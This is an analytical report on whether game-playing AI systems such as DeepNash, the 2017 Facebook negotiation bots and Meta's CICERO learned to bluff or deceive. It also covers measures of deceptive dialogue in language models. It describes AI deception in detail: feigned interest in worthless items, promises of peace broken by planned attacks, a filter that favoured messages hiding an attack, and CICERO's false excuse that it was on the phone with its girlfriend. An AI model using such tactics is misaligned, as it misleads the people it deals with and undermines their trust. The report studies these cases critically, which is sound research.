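### DeepNash and the hidden pieces of Stratego

In Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces and then tries to capture the other's flag. When two pieces meet, both players see their ranks, and the weaker piece leaves the board. The exception is the Spy, the weakest piece that can move, which captures the strongest piece, the 10, if the Spy attacks.

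DeepNash learned Stratego entirely through self-play, without human games. When information is hidden, simple self-play can cycle through strategies without settling, because each side keeps adapting to the other's latest strategy. Perolat and colleagues addressed this by adding a reference strategy, π_reg. If a player takes action a with probability π(a), the training method subtracts η log(π(a)/π_reg(a)) from its reward and adds the corresponding term for its opponent, where η sets the strength of the adjustment. Play then settles at a fixed point, which becomes the next reference strategy. In the idealised version of the method, repeating these steps leads to an equilibrium of the original game.

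The program does not build an explicit model of its opponent or estimate which hidden pieces the opponent has. Even so, Perolat and colleagues show three bluffs from its matches against people:

- In the Scout chase mentioned earlier, DeepNash was after an 8. The opponent took the Scout for the 10, brought up its Spy to capture it and lost the Spy.
- DeepNash moved its real 10 in a way that made it look like a weaker piece. The opponent attacked it with an 8 and lost the 8.
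- DeepNash brought a Scout close to the opponent's 10, where it could easily pass for a Spy. A few moves later, this allowed DeepNash to capture a 5 with its 7.

In the first example, the chase makes sense only because the opponent can't see the Scout's rank. Otherwise, the opponent would have captured the Scout with the 8. This comes close to meeting the intention-based definition, even if DeepNash has no concept of belief.

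DeepNash won 42 of 50 ranked matches on Gravon, an online platform where some of the strongest human players compete. The examples of bluffing come from selected matches, so they show that the program can bluff but not how often. They seem unlikely to be isolated accidents, because the program also hides information in other ways. It sometimes leaves its flag without the usual protection of bombs, which experts think is a good way to stay unpredictable. In one position where it had lost a 7 and an 8 but had identified many of the opponent's strong pieces, it estimated its chance of winning at about 70%.

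This is strong evidence against the claim that agents need a message channel to deceive. The program has no such channel, yet strong human players lose pieces to it because they misjudge what they are facing.

### AlphaStar's feints

The evidence for AlphaStar's distractions in *StarCraft II* is weaker. The game hides part of the map from each player, which makes feints possible. *AI Deception* supports its claim that AlphaStar learned to feint by citing a 2019 article by the journalist Kelsey Piper, rather than an analysis of how often the program feinted or what it would have done otherwise.

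AlphaStar's training also included human games, so if it did feint, it may have learned to do so from people rather than through competition. DeepNash had no human examples, so it cannot have learned to bluff from people.

### Orders as signals in silent Diplomacy

The games discussed so far have two players with opposed interests, or come close to that in practice. No-press Diplomacy has seven players who need each other's help but cannot talk.

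Players in silent Diplomacy can still communicate to some extent. Paquette, Lu and colleagues (2019) explain in *No Press Diplomacy* that players use orders as signals. A player can propose an alliance by supporting a neighbour's unit, threaten war by moving units to a border, or suggest a draw by ordering a convoy to Switzerland.

Some versions of "no-press" Diplomacy let players submit invalid orders, which have no effect on the board. For example, Russia might order its army in St. Petersburg to support an English army in Paris moving to London. This is impossible, but Russia could use the order to suggest that France attack England. Such an order is almost a message, although the player gives up the use of a unit for that turn. These versions therefore have a narrow and awkward message channel.

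An ordinary support order can also mislead. If Germany supports a French unit in spring, France may leave its border undefended, and Germany can attack in autumn. Germany has not said anything false, and France may have read too much into one helpful order. But if Germany gave the support to make France less cautious, the support was deceptive in much the same way as a feint.

### How the silent Diplomacy programs learned

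Paquette and colleagues' program, DipNet, learned to predict human orders from more than 150,000 games. Its input includes the previous turn's orders as well as the board, because these orders help show who is allied with whom. Without them, its accuracy per order dropped from 61.3% to 60.3%. Paquette and colleagues also trained a version that went on to play against itself.

Anthony and colleagues also started from a network that imitated people. At each step, their method samples some possible actions for a player and some likely actions by the others, then picks the action that does best on average. The network learns to copy these choices, and the process repeats. In one variant, the player responds to a mixture of earlier opponents, which makes it less likely to tailor its play to the habits of the latest one.

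SearchBot, from the same year, combined a network trained on human games with a search that looked one turn ahead. *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2021) introduced DORA, which used a similar search but no human data.

| Program | Learned from human games | Improved through self-play | Searches while playing |
|---|---|---|---|
| DipNet | Yes | In one version | No |
| SearchBot | Yes | No | One turn ahead |
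| DORA | No | Yes | One turn ahead |
| Diplodocus | Yes, and stays close to them | Yes | One turn ahead |

DORA's results depended heavily on the number of players. In a two-player version with only France and Austria, it played 26 games against top human players and averaged 78% of the available score, after a correction for luck. It won all 13 of its games as Austria.

In the seven-player game, an average player scores one seventh, or 14.3%. One DORA scored 11.0% against six copies of SearchBot, while one SearchBot scored only 1.1% against six DORAs. Even DORAs from two separate training runs played poorly with each other, each scoring below 8% against six copies of the other.

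Bakhtin and colleagues explain this by the need to coordinate. Two allies can attack a third player in several ways, but the support order has to match the move exactly. If one group always attacks in the north and a newcomer always offers support in the south, the attack fails, even though both may be playing sensibly by their own group's standards. An equilibrium strategy is safe against anyone in a two-player zero-sum game, but with seven players it can be useless among people who follow different conventions. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues give the same reason in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* for self-play doing badly among several humans.

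Self-play alone did not teach DORA the signals that humans use. A player can betray an ally only if someone first treats it as one, which requires signals the other player understands. DORA's failure is therefore not evidence that it was too honest.

### Programs that stay close to human play

Diplodocus kept the self-play but tied it to human habits. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, gave each player in the planning process the objective

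u(π) − λ D(π ‖ τ)

Here u is the expected score, and τ is a strategy that imitates people. D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the player's strategy π is from τ. Raising λ keeps π closer to τ and gives the score less weight.

Suppose that people in some position support their neighbour 90% of the time and attack it 10% of the time. Suppose also that attacking would raise the expected score by 0.05, after allowing for any later retaliation. When planning has settled, the odds of attacking are

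(0.1/0.9) × e^(0.05/λ)

The player attacks about 15% of the time with λ = 0.1 and about 94% of the time with λ = 0.01. How often an agent attacks a neighbour can therefore depend heavily on a single number that its designers choose.

Diplodocus assumes that the other players expect a mixture of player types, with λ between 0.0001 and 0.1 on most turns. It plays with λ = 0.0001 because the others don't know its true type. Its plans therefore account for the chance that they expect it to be more conventional than it is. This alone is not deception, because the program didn't cause the mistaken expectation. But a player that plans this way could profit from a neighbour's trust without making a promise.

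Bakhtin and colleagues entered two versions of Diplodocus in a tournament of 200 games, each with one program and six anonymous humans. Among the 43 humans and programs that played at least five games, the two versions ranked first and third, with average scores of 27% and 26%. DORA averaged 13% and came 32nd. The margins of error are too wide to show that Diplodocus is better than the best humans, but it almost certainly played better with people than DORA did.

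### Has anyone measured betrayal without words?

Three expert players reviewed games from the tournament without knowing which program was which. One commented on BRBot, which was trained to do as well as possible against players that imitate humans and never adapt. BRBot sent friendly signals to every neighbour at once but was still inclined to "stab", the players' term for attacking an ally. The expert found this "a little duplicitous" and thought it unlikely to work repeatedly.

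This resembles the prediction for agents that learn against credulous listeners. An opponent that never adapts can't learn to distrust a friendly order, so BRBot had no incentive to make its friendly orders a reliable sign of cooperation. However, this is one expert's impression of seven games, and the other two described many of BRBot's support orders as random or nonsensical, so what looked like false friendship may have been bad coordination.

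Paquette and colleagues counted acts of cooperation rather than deception. They calculated what share of support orders went to another player's units, and how many of those orders were effective, meaning that the attack or defence would have failed without them.

| Who played | Support orders given to another player | Share of these that were effective |
|---|---|---|
| People, no messages | 14.7% | 7.7% |
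| People, public messages only | 11.8% | 12.1% |
| People, private messages | 14.4% | 23.6% |
| DipNet, trained on human games | 7.4% | 10.2% |
| DipNet after self-play | 9.1% | 5.3% |

People supported each other about as often with private messages as without them, but their support was three times as likely to make a difference. This suggests the channel helps allies coordinate. But players chose which version to play, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. Self-play made DipNet offer support more often but less usefully, which fits what happened to DORA.

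Neither figure measures how often players were betrayed. Researchers could count attacks on a player whom the attacker had supported a turn earlier, but some of these would be ordinary changes of plan, and the victim may never have taken the support as an offer of peace. Without messages, it is hard to tell what the attacker had committed to. Later researchers avoided this problem by giving silent Diplomacy agents explicit contracts to keep or break.

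### The open board and the silence

Kuhn poker allows a cleaner comparison than any two of the full-size games. If the players turn their cards face up, bluffing disappears, because a player with a queen can see the jack and will call. The players are still silent and still have opposed interests, so the hidden cards must have made bluffing worthwhile. If the cards stay hidden and the players may chat, there is still an equilibrium in which they ignore the chat and bluff as before. The first player loses 1/18 of a chip per hand on average, whether or not the players can chat.

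Chess and Stratego are both silent contests between two opposed players, but only the Stratego program, which can hide its pieces, bluffs. Bakhtin and colleagues write that communication "has no value" in chess, Go and poker. Poker players still bluff, so a game can involve deception even when messages aren't useful.

The lack of a message channel in chess may still matter against weaker opponents. A program that could talk might pretend to have overlooked a threat, and a credulous human might walk into the trap. AlphaZero has neither hidden pieces nor a way to talk, and it learned by playing an opponent that could spot traps as well as it could set them. Its record therefore cannot show that silence is what keeps a program from deceiving.

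## The 2017 negotiation bots that feigned interest in worthless items

In 2017, Facebook researchers trained negotiation bots that could write to their partners in English. *Deal or No Deal?* (Lewis, Yarats and colleagues, 2017) reports that the bots "learnt to deceive" by trying to score points, without anyone designing them to. The paper's evidence for this is thin, and the bot makes no false statement in its one worked example. If the bots did learn to deceive, that is good evidence that a message channel and a moderate conflict of interest are enough to produce deception.

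### The game

Two players see the same five to seven books, hats and balls. Each player has a private value for each type of item, and the whole collection is worth 10 points to each of them. Every item is worth something to at least one player, and some are worth something to both, so the players can't both get 10 points.

The players chat until one of them signals that they have a deal. Each then separately reports who gets what, and if the reports differ, both players score zero. After ten turns they may give up, in which case both also score zero.

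Only the final reports affect the score, so the messages are cheap talk. Both players want a deal, but each would like more of the items that both value. Each also has a reason to hide its preferences, because if you know that I want only the hats, you can ask for everything else and one of the hats as well.

### Imitation, practice and planning ahead

Lewis and colleagues first paid crowd workers to play the game with each other and collected 5,808 conversations, which averaged 6.6 turns of about eight words each. About 80% ended in a deal, and the average score was 6.0.

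The researchers then trained a neural network to predict these conversations word by word from one player's point of view, along with the final split. The training reduced

L = −Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₀…xₜ₋₁, g) − α Σⱼ log p(oⱼ | x, g)

where g is the list of items and their values, xₜ is a word of the conversation x, and oⱼ is part of the final split. The weight α was 0.5. This teaches the network what people tend to say in a given situation, whether or not it earns them points. The resulting imitation model wrote fluent English but compromised too readily.

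In the next stage, one copy of the network practised against another by reinforcement learning, which makes a behaviour more likely when it leads to a good result. If the learner's score r was above its recent average μ, the method made the words it had used more likely, and if r was below μ, it made them less likely. Later words counted for more. In a conversation of T words, the outcome affected word t in proportion to

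0.95^(T−t) × (r − μ)

If the average is 6 and the score is 10, the last word has a weight of 4 and a word twenty places earlier has a weight of about 1.4, whether or not the words were true.

Lewis and colleagues trained only one of the two copies, because when they updated both, the bots' language drifted away from human English. Two bots can divide hats just as well in a private code as in English. The other copy stayed frozen as an imitation of the crowd workers. After every four updates from practice, the researchers also gave the learner one update on human conversations. They call this training self-play, although the partner didn't improve along with the learner as AlphaZero's opponent did.

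Finally, the bot planned during the conversation, using what the paper calls rollouts. Before each turn, the bot drew 10 candidate messages from its network and simulated the rest of the conversation five times for each. It then sent the message with the highest average score, adjusted for the chance that the two final reports would not match.

Suppose the partner has offered a deal worth 5 points, which the bot would get in every simulation if it accepted. If a tougher demand earns 10 points in three simulations and leads to no deal in the other two, it averages 6, so the bot makes the demand. The network also generates the partner's side of these simulations, so the bot plans against a simulated partner based on human conversations.

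Lewis and colleagues mention deception when they explain why planning should help. The crowd workers were generally honest, so the imitation model would assign a deceptive message a low probability, even though the message might earn a high score. Rollouts can select such a message, but only if it is among the ten candidates.

### A deal over two hats

The paper's example of feigned interest comes from a conversation between a person and the full system, which used both reinforcement learning and rollouts. They had these items to divide:

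| | 4 books | 2 hats | 1 ball |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of each item to the bot | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Value of each item to the human | 1 | 2 | 2 |

The bot began by offering the ball in exchange for everything else, which would have given the human 2 points. The human refused and said that the ball was "not going to give me anything". The bot then asked for the hats and offered the human the rest. The human agreed, and the bot got 10 points to the human's 6.

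The bot appeared to make a large concession by giving up the books and the ball, which were worth nothing to it. If it had asked for only the hats at the start, the human might have suggested that they take one hat each and that the human keep everything else, which would have given the bot 5 points and the human 8. A human who has just won four books from a partner who seemed reluctant to give them up may be less inclined to ask for a hat too.

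However, neither of the bot's offers was a lie. It proposed one split and then another, and never claimed that the books were valuable. The human came closer to lying, since the ball was worth 2 points to them, although they may have meant only that the offer was too low.

The opening demand may not have been a tactic. The bot would have scored 10 whether the human accepted the first offer or the second. Asking for worthless books doesn't lower the bot's score if the partner agrees, so a bot with no preference about books would sometimes ask for them. The demand counts as deception under the intention-based definition only if the bot asked for the books because of the effect on the human. Lewis and colleagues didn't test this. They could have checked whether the bot still asked for the books when its simulated partner would give up the hats anyway.

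Two other conversations in the paper make the pattern harder to interpret. In one, the bot immediately offered the human the balls, which were worth nothing to it, then held out for the book and the hat. It was quite open about what it wanted and still got 10 points to the human's 6, the same result as in the first example. In the other, the bot asked for all the books and hats and eventually gave up the books, which were worth a point each to it. That was a real concession, but it came after a similarly large opening demand. Perhaps the bot opened with large demands and gave way later, and some of the items it gave up happened to be worthless.

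### Results against people

Lewis and colleagues tested four versions of the bot with crowd workers, who believed they were talking to other people. The table lists the bot's score first, and the average over all negotiations counts a failure to agree as zero.

| Version | Average score, all talks | Average score, agreed deals | Talks agreed with people | Talks agreed with the imitation model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
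| Imitation only | 4.7 to 5.8 | 6.2 to 7.6 | 76.5% | 87.9% |
| With reinforcement learning | 4.3 to 5.0 | 6.4 to 7.5 | 67.3% | 89.9% |
| With rollouts | 5.2 to 5.4 | 7.1 to 7.4 | 72.1% | 92.9% |
| With both | 4.6 to 4.2 | 8.0 to 7.1 | 57.2% | 94.4% |

The full system was the only version that outscored its human partners, but its own average was no better than the imitation model's. It outscored them because the humans averaged only 4.2 against it, compared with 5.8 against the imitation model. Its deals were usually good, but more than four in ten negotiations ended without one.

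Lewis and colleagues blame the bots' stubbornness. The versions that pursued points tended to rephrase the same demand every turn, and many people preferred getting nothing to giving in. Feigned interest may have helped in some conversations, but these results can't show that it did. The bots' tactics as a whole didn't raise the full system's average score against people.

### What could have produced the behaviour

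The paper doesn't show whether training made the bots feign interest more often, as the claim that they "learned to deceive" implies. It reports "numerous cases" but not how often they happened, and it doesn't compare the bots with the imitation model or with the crowd workers, who may also have asked for things they didn't want.

Lewis and colleagues attribute the feigned interest to the pursuit of points. This is plausible, since the reward doesn't depend on honesty and hiding a preference can help in bargaining. *PieArena* (2026), a study of language models negotiating in realistic scenarios, offers some indirect support. Among deals reached in 3,270 runs, telling one more lie per message than the other side was associated with a share of the gains about 3.2 percentage points larger. That is a very large gap in lying, and a more typical gap was associated with about 1.9 points. The analysis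 controlled for which models were playing, but they may also have bargained harder in other ways when they lied more. It also covered only successful negotiations, so it would miss any deals that lying prevented.

Another possibility is that the bots copied the tactic from people. Asking for too much and then backing down is a common way to haggle, and the crowd workers had good reason to try it. They may have made inflated demands while describing their values honestly. When the imitation model talked to another bot, 76% of its messages appeared word for word in the human data. Rollouts alone only choose among messages that the imitation model produces, so any feigned interest in the rollout-only version began as imitation of human messages, and planning at most made it more frequent.

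The training partner may also have made the tactic too easy. If most crowd workers asked for things they wanted, their partners could reasonably take a request for books as a sign that the requester valued them. A network that imitates those partners' replies will respond the same way to a feigned request, because it has no access to the values behind it. The network was also frozen, so it couldn't learn to discount such requests. The bots were in a similar position to Crawford's attacker when most defenders are believers.

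A partner that rarely walks away makes inflated demands cheap as well. In the game with the hats, suppose that an honest request for both hats succeeds with probability p, and otherwise the players take one each. The bot then expects 5 + 5p points. Suppose that asking for the books first raises the chance of getting both hats to q, but makes the partner walk away with probability w. The bot now expects

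(1 − w)(5 + 5q)

With p = 0.5 and q = 0.8, feigning interest is worthwhile only if w is below 1/6. The full system failed to reach a deal with the imitation model in 5.6% of negotiations and with people in 42.8%. These failures had many causes, so they don't measure w directly, but they show how a tactic that works in training could do poorly against people.

There is better evidence that training against a partner that doesn't learn makes bots stubborn. He, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Decoupling Strategy and Generation in Negotiation Dialogues*, trained bots on the same game against a fixed bot that imitated human players. That partner often gave in when a bot insisted for a few turns, while real people became annoyed. One of the bots trained to score points reached a deal with people in 33% of talks, compared with 78% when people played each other. It typically picked an offer and repeated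 a sentence such as "i need the ball".

I would not be surprised if all of these explanations were partly right, with people supplying the messages, the reward reinforcing the ones that worked, and a credulous partner allowing them to work. A researcher could separate them by counting how often people and each version of the bot ask for a worthless item and later give it up. If the imitation model does this as often as the full system, the reward didn't cause it. If the full system does it more often, training it against a partner that keeps learning would show how much of the increase depends on the partner being credulous.

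### Would bare offers have been enough?

The bot could have made both of its moves in the hat example without English. It asked for four books and two hats, and then for two hats. A human who saw only those two offers would have the same reason to think the bot wanted the books. In this report's terms, the behaviour is closer to a feint than a lie.

Offers made in the chat are still messages, because only the final reports affect the score. Limiting the bot to offers would restrict the message channel but not remove it. Removing it would require making every offer a move that takes effect if the other player accepts, as in the version of the game in *Combining Tree-Search, Generative Models, and Nash Bargaining Concepts in Game-Theoretic Reinforcement Learning* (2023), where players take turns making proposals. Even then, the bot could open in the same way, since it would get 10 points if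 the human accepted. It would run a risk only if it asked for books instead of a hat, because the human might accept.

He et al. came close to testing what the words contribute. One of their bots chose its messages word by word. Another chose from fewer than ten types of act, such as proposing a split, insisting or agreeing, and a separate program then found a suitable human-written sentence. The second bot had no act for stating what an item was worth to it. When trained to score points, it was about as stubborn as the first and reached a deal with people in 38% of talks. Its strategy therefore didn't depend on choosing words, although its partners still read English sentences. He et al. didn't count how often either bot feigned interest.

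Free text lets a bot do things that offers don't, such as claim that the books are worth 8 points to it or invent a reason for wanting them. The bot in the *Deal or No Deal?* example does neither, so the example gives little support to the idea that language made the deception possible.

### Later studies with language models

Liao, Tomlin and Klein (2024) returned to the game in *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games*, using GPT-3.5, a general-purpose language model from OpenAI. In each of up to ten rounds, the model played 500 games against itself, and the researchers then trained it further on the conversations that scored above average. Here both sides changed together, but the model kept using understandable English, possibly because there were so few rounds.

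Its average score against people rose from 0.8 to 4.9, mainly because it learned to complete a deal. Liao and colleagues also used a stronger model, GPT-4, to look for messages that lied about an item's value, proposed an impossible split or contradicted what the players had agreed. The share of such messages fell from 27% to 6%. They contrast this with the earlier bots, which they say lied more after self-play, but Lewis and colleagues never reported how often those bots lied.

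The share probably fell more because the model made fewer mistakes than because it became more honest. It fell by almost as much, from 24% to 4%, in a version where both players received the sum of their scores and had no reason to lie. The count also combines lies with confusion, and it would not include a request for worthless books. Still, the model improved its score a great deal while making fewer false or inconsistent statements, so a model can learn to earn points in this game without learning to lie.

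A measure that could detect feigned interest comes from Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL*. They call it belief misalignment, and it tracks how far a speaker moves the listener's beliefs from the truth:

(1/n) × (‖φ − bₙ‖ − ‖φ − b₀‖)

Here φ is the list of true facts, and b₀ and bₙ are the listener's beliefs before and after the speaker's n messages. Another language model estimates these beliefs. If a demand for books makes the listener overestimate their value to the speaker, the measure rises even though the speaker has said nothing false. Across four tasks, the measure had a correlation of 0.79 with human ratings of deceptiveness, compared with 0.61 for a count of false statements.

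*Deal or No Deal* was one of the four tasks. Abdulhai and colleagues conclude that it produced the least deception, and its average belief misalignment was the lowest, at 0.36. This is a rescaled score, so it doesn't mean that 36% of messages were deceptive. But the game also had the highest rate of messages that a language model judged to be false, at about 40%.

The researchers also varied the instructions. The next table averages their results for the seven models they tested under all four conditions in this game.

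| Instruction to the model | Average belief misalignment |
|---|---|
| Only the rules of the game | 0.31 |
| Lie to the other agent | 0.43 |
| Be honest about preferences | 0.43 |
| Maximise utility at all costs | 0.43 |

Telling the models to be honest raised the score as much as telling them to lie. Either the models largely ignored the content of the instruction, or the score was measuring something other than deception. Some of the paper's conclusions about this game also conflict with its figures. Abdulhai and colleagues write that telling models to maximise utility markedly reduces belief misalignment, but the score rose for seven of the eight models, in one case by only 0.01. They say GPT-4o-mini was among the models most affected by an instruction to lie, yet its score fell from 0.48 to 0.47. It would be unwise to rely on these results to estimate how often language models deceive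 in this game.

Abdulhai and colleagues' best-known result, a 77.6% reduction in deception, comes from a different task, in which a seller tries to persuade a buyer to view a house. They trained a small language model by reinforcement learning over whole conversations, rewarding it for low belief misalignment. Its misalignment score was 0.11, compared with 0.49 for the standard instruction-tuned version. The seller could still say anything, so changing the reward was enough to make it less misleading. It also became less successful at its task, scoring 0.40 compared with 0.53, a drop of about a quarter that the researchers do not consider significant.

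## CICERO: promises made and broken in Diplomacy

CICERO is close to a silent Diplomacy agent with a message channel added. Like Diplodocus, it plans by looking for moves that score well and stay close to how humans play. It could attack a friendly neighbour without sending any messages, but the channel lets it first promise not to attack.

Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues describe CICERO in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy by combining language models with strategic reasoning* (2022). They entered it in an online league, where it played 40 games against 82 people, with five minutes of negotiation per turn. They did not tell these players that one of their opponents was a program, partly to see whether it could pass for a person. CICERO sent 5,277 messages and averaged 25.8% of the available score, compared with 12.4% for the people it played. It finished in the top 10% of participants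 who played more than one game.

### From a plan to a message

CICERO's planner predicts what every player will do and picks CICERO's orders. The dialogue model, a 2.7-billion-parameter language model, writes the messages. It receives the conversation so far, the board state and an "intent", a set of planned actions for CICERO and the player it is writing to. If the intent has CICERO moving into Bulgaria with the other player's support, the message might ask for that support.

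To learn this, the dialogue model needed examples of messages paired with the plans behind them. The researchers had nearly 13 million messages from 40,408 games between people, but the players had not recorded their plans. The orders the players eventually gave are a poor substitute for those plans. Suppose England offers to support a French attack on Belgium and then attacks France. A model trained on that offer paired with the attack learns to make friendly offers before attacking.

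The researchers therefore paired each message with the actions it seemed to propose. A separate labelling model read the conversation up to that message and predicted what the two players would do if they meant what they said. According to the supplement to Brown, Dinan and colleagues (2022), the researchers trained this model only on turns where the players had probably been truthful. They estimated how likely each turn was to be followed by a message such as "you lied to me last turn", and dropped the 5% of turns where this was most likely. On 194 messages they labelled by hand, the final model predicted the right orders 97% of the time, compared with 77% for the simplest version. Dropping the suspicious turns accounted for four percentage points of the difference.

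*AI Deception*, the survey by Park and colleagues, cites the "truthful" data as one of Meta's efforts to make CICERO honest. Meta used this data to train the labelling model, but the dialogue model still learned from human lies, each paired with the actions the liar claimed to be planning. If the labels were right, the dialogue model learned to describe whatever plan it received, so CICERO's honesty depended on that plan being the real one. The planner supplied the real plan for CICERO's own orders on the current turn.

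Two expert players, both members of the research team, rated messages that the model wrote for 126 situations. They judged 93% of the unfiltered messages to be consistent with CICERO's plan, compared with 76% for a language model that saw neither the plan nor the board.

Training made the 2017 negotiation bots more likely to use words that led to a high score, but CICERO's dialogue model learned only to imitate people. Although the planner improved through self-play, the copies playing each other exchanged no messages, because simulating conversations would have taken too much computation. Competition therefore could not teach the dialogue model to lie, but it could teach the planner when to attack an ally.

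### How an honest message becomes a broken promise

CICERO recomputes its intent every time it sends or receives a message, and at the end of the turn it plays the latest version. Suppose CICERO is playing France, plans to stay out of the English Channel, and tells England so. Germany then proposes a joint attack on England. CICERO replans based on the new conversation, now prefers to attack, and sends a fleet into the Channel. Each message it sent matched its plan at the time, but it still broke its promise to England.

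CICERO's earlier words did have some influence on its orders. It played the action a with the highest value of

u(a) + 0.003 log τ(a)

Here u(a) is the expected score, as a share of the total, and τ(a) is the estimated probability that a person would choose a after the same conversation. Suppose that after promising peace, people keep the promise 90% of the time and make a particular attack 1% of the time. CICERO makes that attack if it raises the expected score by more than

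0.003 × log(0.90/0.01) ≈ 0.0135

An average player scores 0.143, so CICERO would break the promise for a gain of less than a tenth of that. This term worked more like a tie-breaker than a rule about keeping promises, because, according to Brown and colleagues, it made CICERO prefer to be consistent with its messages when several actions had similar values.

The expected score also left out some of the consequences of breaking a promise, because the network that estimated it received the board and recent orders but not the conversation. Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that CICERO did not model how its messages might affect its relationship with another player over the rest of the game. A person who breaks a promise has to deal with an angry neighbour for several turns, but CICERO could account for this only as far as the board and the orders revealed it.

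Promises about later turns depended even less on the planner, which chose actions only for the current turn. A model that imitated people's stated intentions supplied the intended moves for later turns. If CICERO offered to help someone next year, the offer reflected what people tend to propose in such a position, and the planner had not yet evaluated whether to carry it out.

The short turns created another source of inconsistency. The researchers used a separate machine for each of CICERO's six conversations so that it could keep up. The machines worked independently, and an incoming message restarted only the one handling that conversation. Brown and colleagues note that CICERO's messages could therefore lag slightly behind what other players had said. CICERO could describe one plan to England while working out a different one with Germany.

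### Keeping quiet about an attack

Telling another player the real plan is a bad idea when the plan is to attack that player. Brown and colleagues compare it to announcing "rock" before a game of rock-paper-scissors. To avoid this, they generated several candidate messages and filtered them. Most filters screened for nonsense, repetition or rudeness, but two affected CICERO's honesty.

A correspondence filter dropped messages that contradicted CICERO's plan. It estimated the probability of CICERO's planned action with and without the message, and rejected any message that made that action noticeably less likely. For example, a promise not to enter Belgium should fail this test when CICERO plans to enter Belgium. The researchers calibrated the filter on 1,013 messages from games with an early version of CICERO, 20 of which contradicted CICERO's plan. The filter caught 65% of the contradictory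 messages and also rejected 24% of the others.

A value filter dropped messages that would help the recipient resist CICERO's plan. For each of eight candidate messages, the filter predicted the recipient's response and calculated CICERO's expected score if CICERO carried out the plan. When the best and worst scores differed by at least 0.007, or by a factor of at least 1.1, the filter removed the three lowest-scoring messages and CICERO chose at random from the other five.

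Suppose an attack on a neighbour has an expected score of 0.20 if the neighbour leaves a province open and 0.16 if the neighbour guards it. The table shows how three possible messages might compare.

| Message | Chance that the neighbour guards the province | CICERO's expected score |
|---|---|---|
| Announces the attack | 90% | 0.164 |
| Discusses another part of the board | 30% | 0.188 |
| Promises not to attack | 10% | 0.196 |

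The value filter would probably remove the announcement. It would let the false promise through, since that scores highest of the three, so only the correspondence filter could stop the lie. If both filters work, CICERO is left with messages that avoid the subject.

The correspondence filter may have worked least well on denials of surprise attacks, where it mattered most. Its threshold was a drop of 0.005, apparently in plain probability. If the prediction model gave a surprise attack a probability below 0.005, no denial could lower that probability enough to trigger the filter.

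Avoiding the subject is not deceptive in itself, since the neighbour may remain unsure. But if CICERO has already promised peace and then changed its plan, the neighbour has a false belief that came from CICERO's message, and the value filter favours messages that leave this belief in place. The filter also selects messages for their effect on what the recipient does. Imitating human text would not satisfy that part of the intention-based definition. But the filter affected only about 15% of messages, and it removed the worst candidates without looking for the best one, so it was better suited to preventing blunders than to finding the most misleading message.

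### What Meta's researchers said about honesty

Bakhtin and colleagues write that they reached human-level play by making CICERO "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners", in a game where dishonesty is common. They also acknowledge that it occasionally sent messages that contradicted its plans. *We need to talk about Cicero*, a later LessWrong post, is therefore not quite right to say that the paper mentions no misbehaviour, although the paper treats these messages as errors rather than dishonesty.

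Mike Lewis, a member of the team, made a stronger claim on Twitter. According to Rock Paper Shotgun's *Meta's new AI can beat human players at Diplomacy*, he wrote that CICERO was "designed to never intentionally backstab" but that "sometimes it changes its mind". *AI Deception* quotes only the first part. The team's Reddit account, MetaAI_Official, similarly said in a question-and-answer session that CICERO did not always do what it had discussed, because it might change its mind about its moves, but that it did not intentionally lie to mislead people.

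This is a mostly fair description of the design. CICERO had no procedure for choosing a false statement and then trying to get another player to believe it. But the answer leaves out the value filter, which made CICERO less likely to send a message disclosing that its plan had changed.

The team also presented honesty as an advantage. In the same Reddit answer, they said that the best players rarely lie because lying destroys trust, and Meta's page about CICERO attributes its strength to "its use of honesty". Vice's *Meta's Board Gaming AI Learned Not to Lie* reports that the designers made CICERO "totally honest", which is more than Bakhtin and colleagues claim. None of this shows that honesty helped CICERO win. The supplement compares many versions of the program in simulated games, but none of them plans lies. A version whose messages had no connection to its plans did at least as well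 as the original.

### Planned lies, changed plans and errors

Park and colleagues searched the league transcripts and reached a much harsher conclusion. They call CICERO "an expert liar" and accuse it of premeditated deception, betrayal and bald-faced lies. Their examples need to be examined separately, because the same message can come from a planned lie, a changed plan or a language-model error.

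The most serious example is from game 438141, in which CICERO played France. It agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea, then promised to help England against any invader there. Once England believed this, CICERO told Germany that the two of them were ready to attack. Park and colleagues argue that CICERO cannot have changed plans after making the promise to England, because it had already planned the attack with Germany.

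The order of events rules out the simplest version of Meta's explanation, in which an honest promise came before a change of plan. But the plan may have changed more than once, or the machine writing to England may have been using an older plan than the machine writing to Germany. An offer to help if someone invades may also concern later turns, for which the planner had chosen no moves. Or the dialogue model may have written a reassurance that contradicted a current plan to attack, and the correspondence filter may have missed it.

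Only this last possibility involves CICERO promising protection while it was planning to attack. Even then, it is hard to see how CICERO could have built what Park and colleagues call "a fake alliance" in order to exploit it, since the program did not reason about how trust gained in one turn would help it in another. But within a single turn, the value filter may have favoured the reassurance because it made England less likely to defend itself. This is the best candidate for deception among the examples. A log of the intents behind each message would show which explanation is right.

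England was misled in any case, but one exchange cannot establish the systematic pattern that Park and colleagues' definition requires.

In the same game, CICERO agreed with England to create a demilitarized zone, an area that both sides keep free of units, and soon afterwards proposed to Germany that they attack England. A changed plan explains this well, because the planner starts again after every message and such agreements usually cover turns that it hasn't considered. But a person who changed their mind and kept quiet so that England would leave its border open would be deceiving England from then on. If CICERO didn't warn England, the value filter may have contributed to its silence, and a changed plan would then be only part of the explanation.

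In another game, CICERO played Austria and attacked Russia after agreeing not to. When the person playing Russia asked why, it said it had expected Russia to make safe gains in Turkey and then stab Austria. The attack was probably another changed plan. The answer is harder to interpret, because the dialogue model was given the planner's chosen moves but not the reasons for them, and Brown and colleagues list explaining complicated moves among its weaknesses. The planner may have predicted a Russian attack, but the dialogue model could have written the same excuse without such a prediction, because people often say such things after a stab.

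CICERO also made a false statement unrelated to its moves. Its servers failed for ten minutes during a game, and when CICERO returned, a player asked where it had been. It replied that it was on the phone with its girlfriend. Park and colleagues call this a bald-faced lie and suggest that it may have made the player trust CICERO more.

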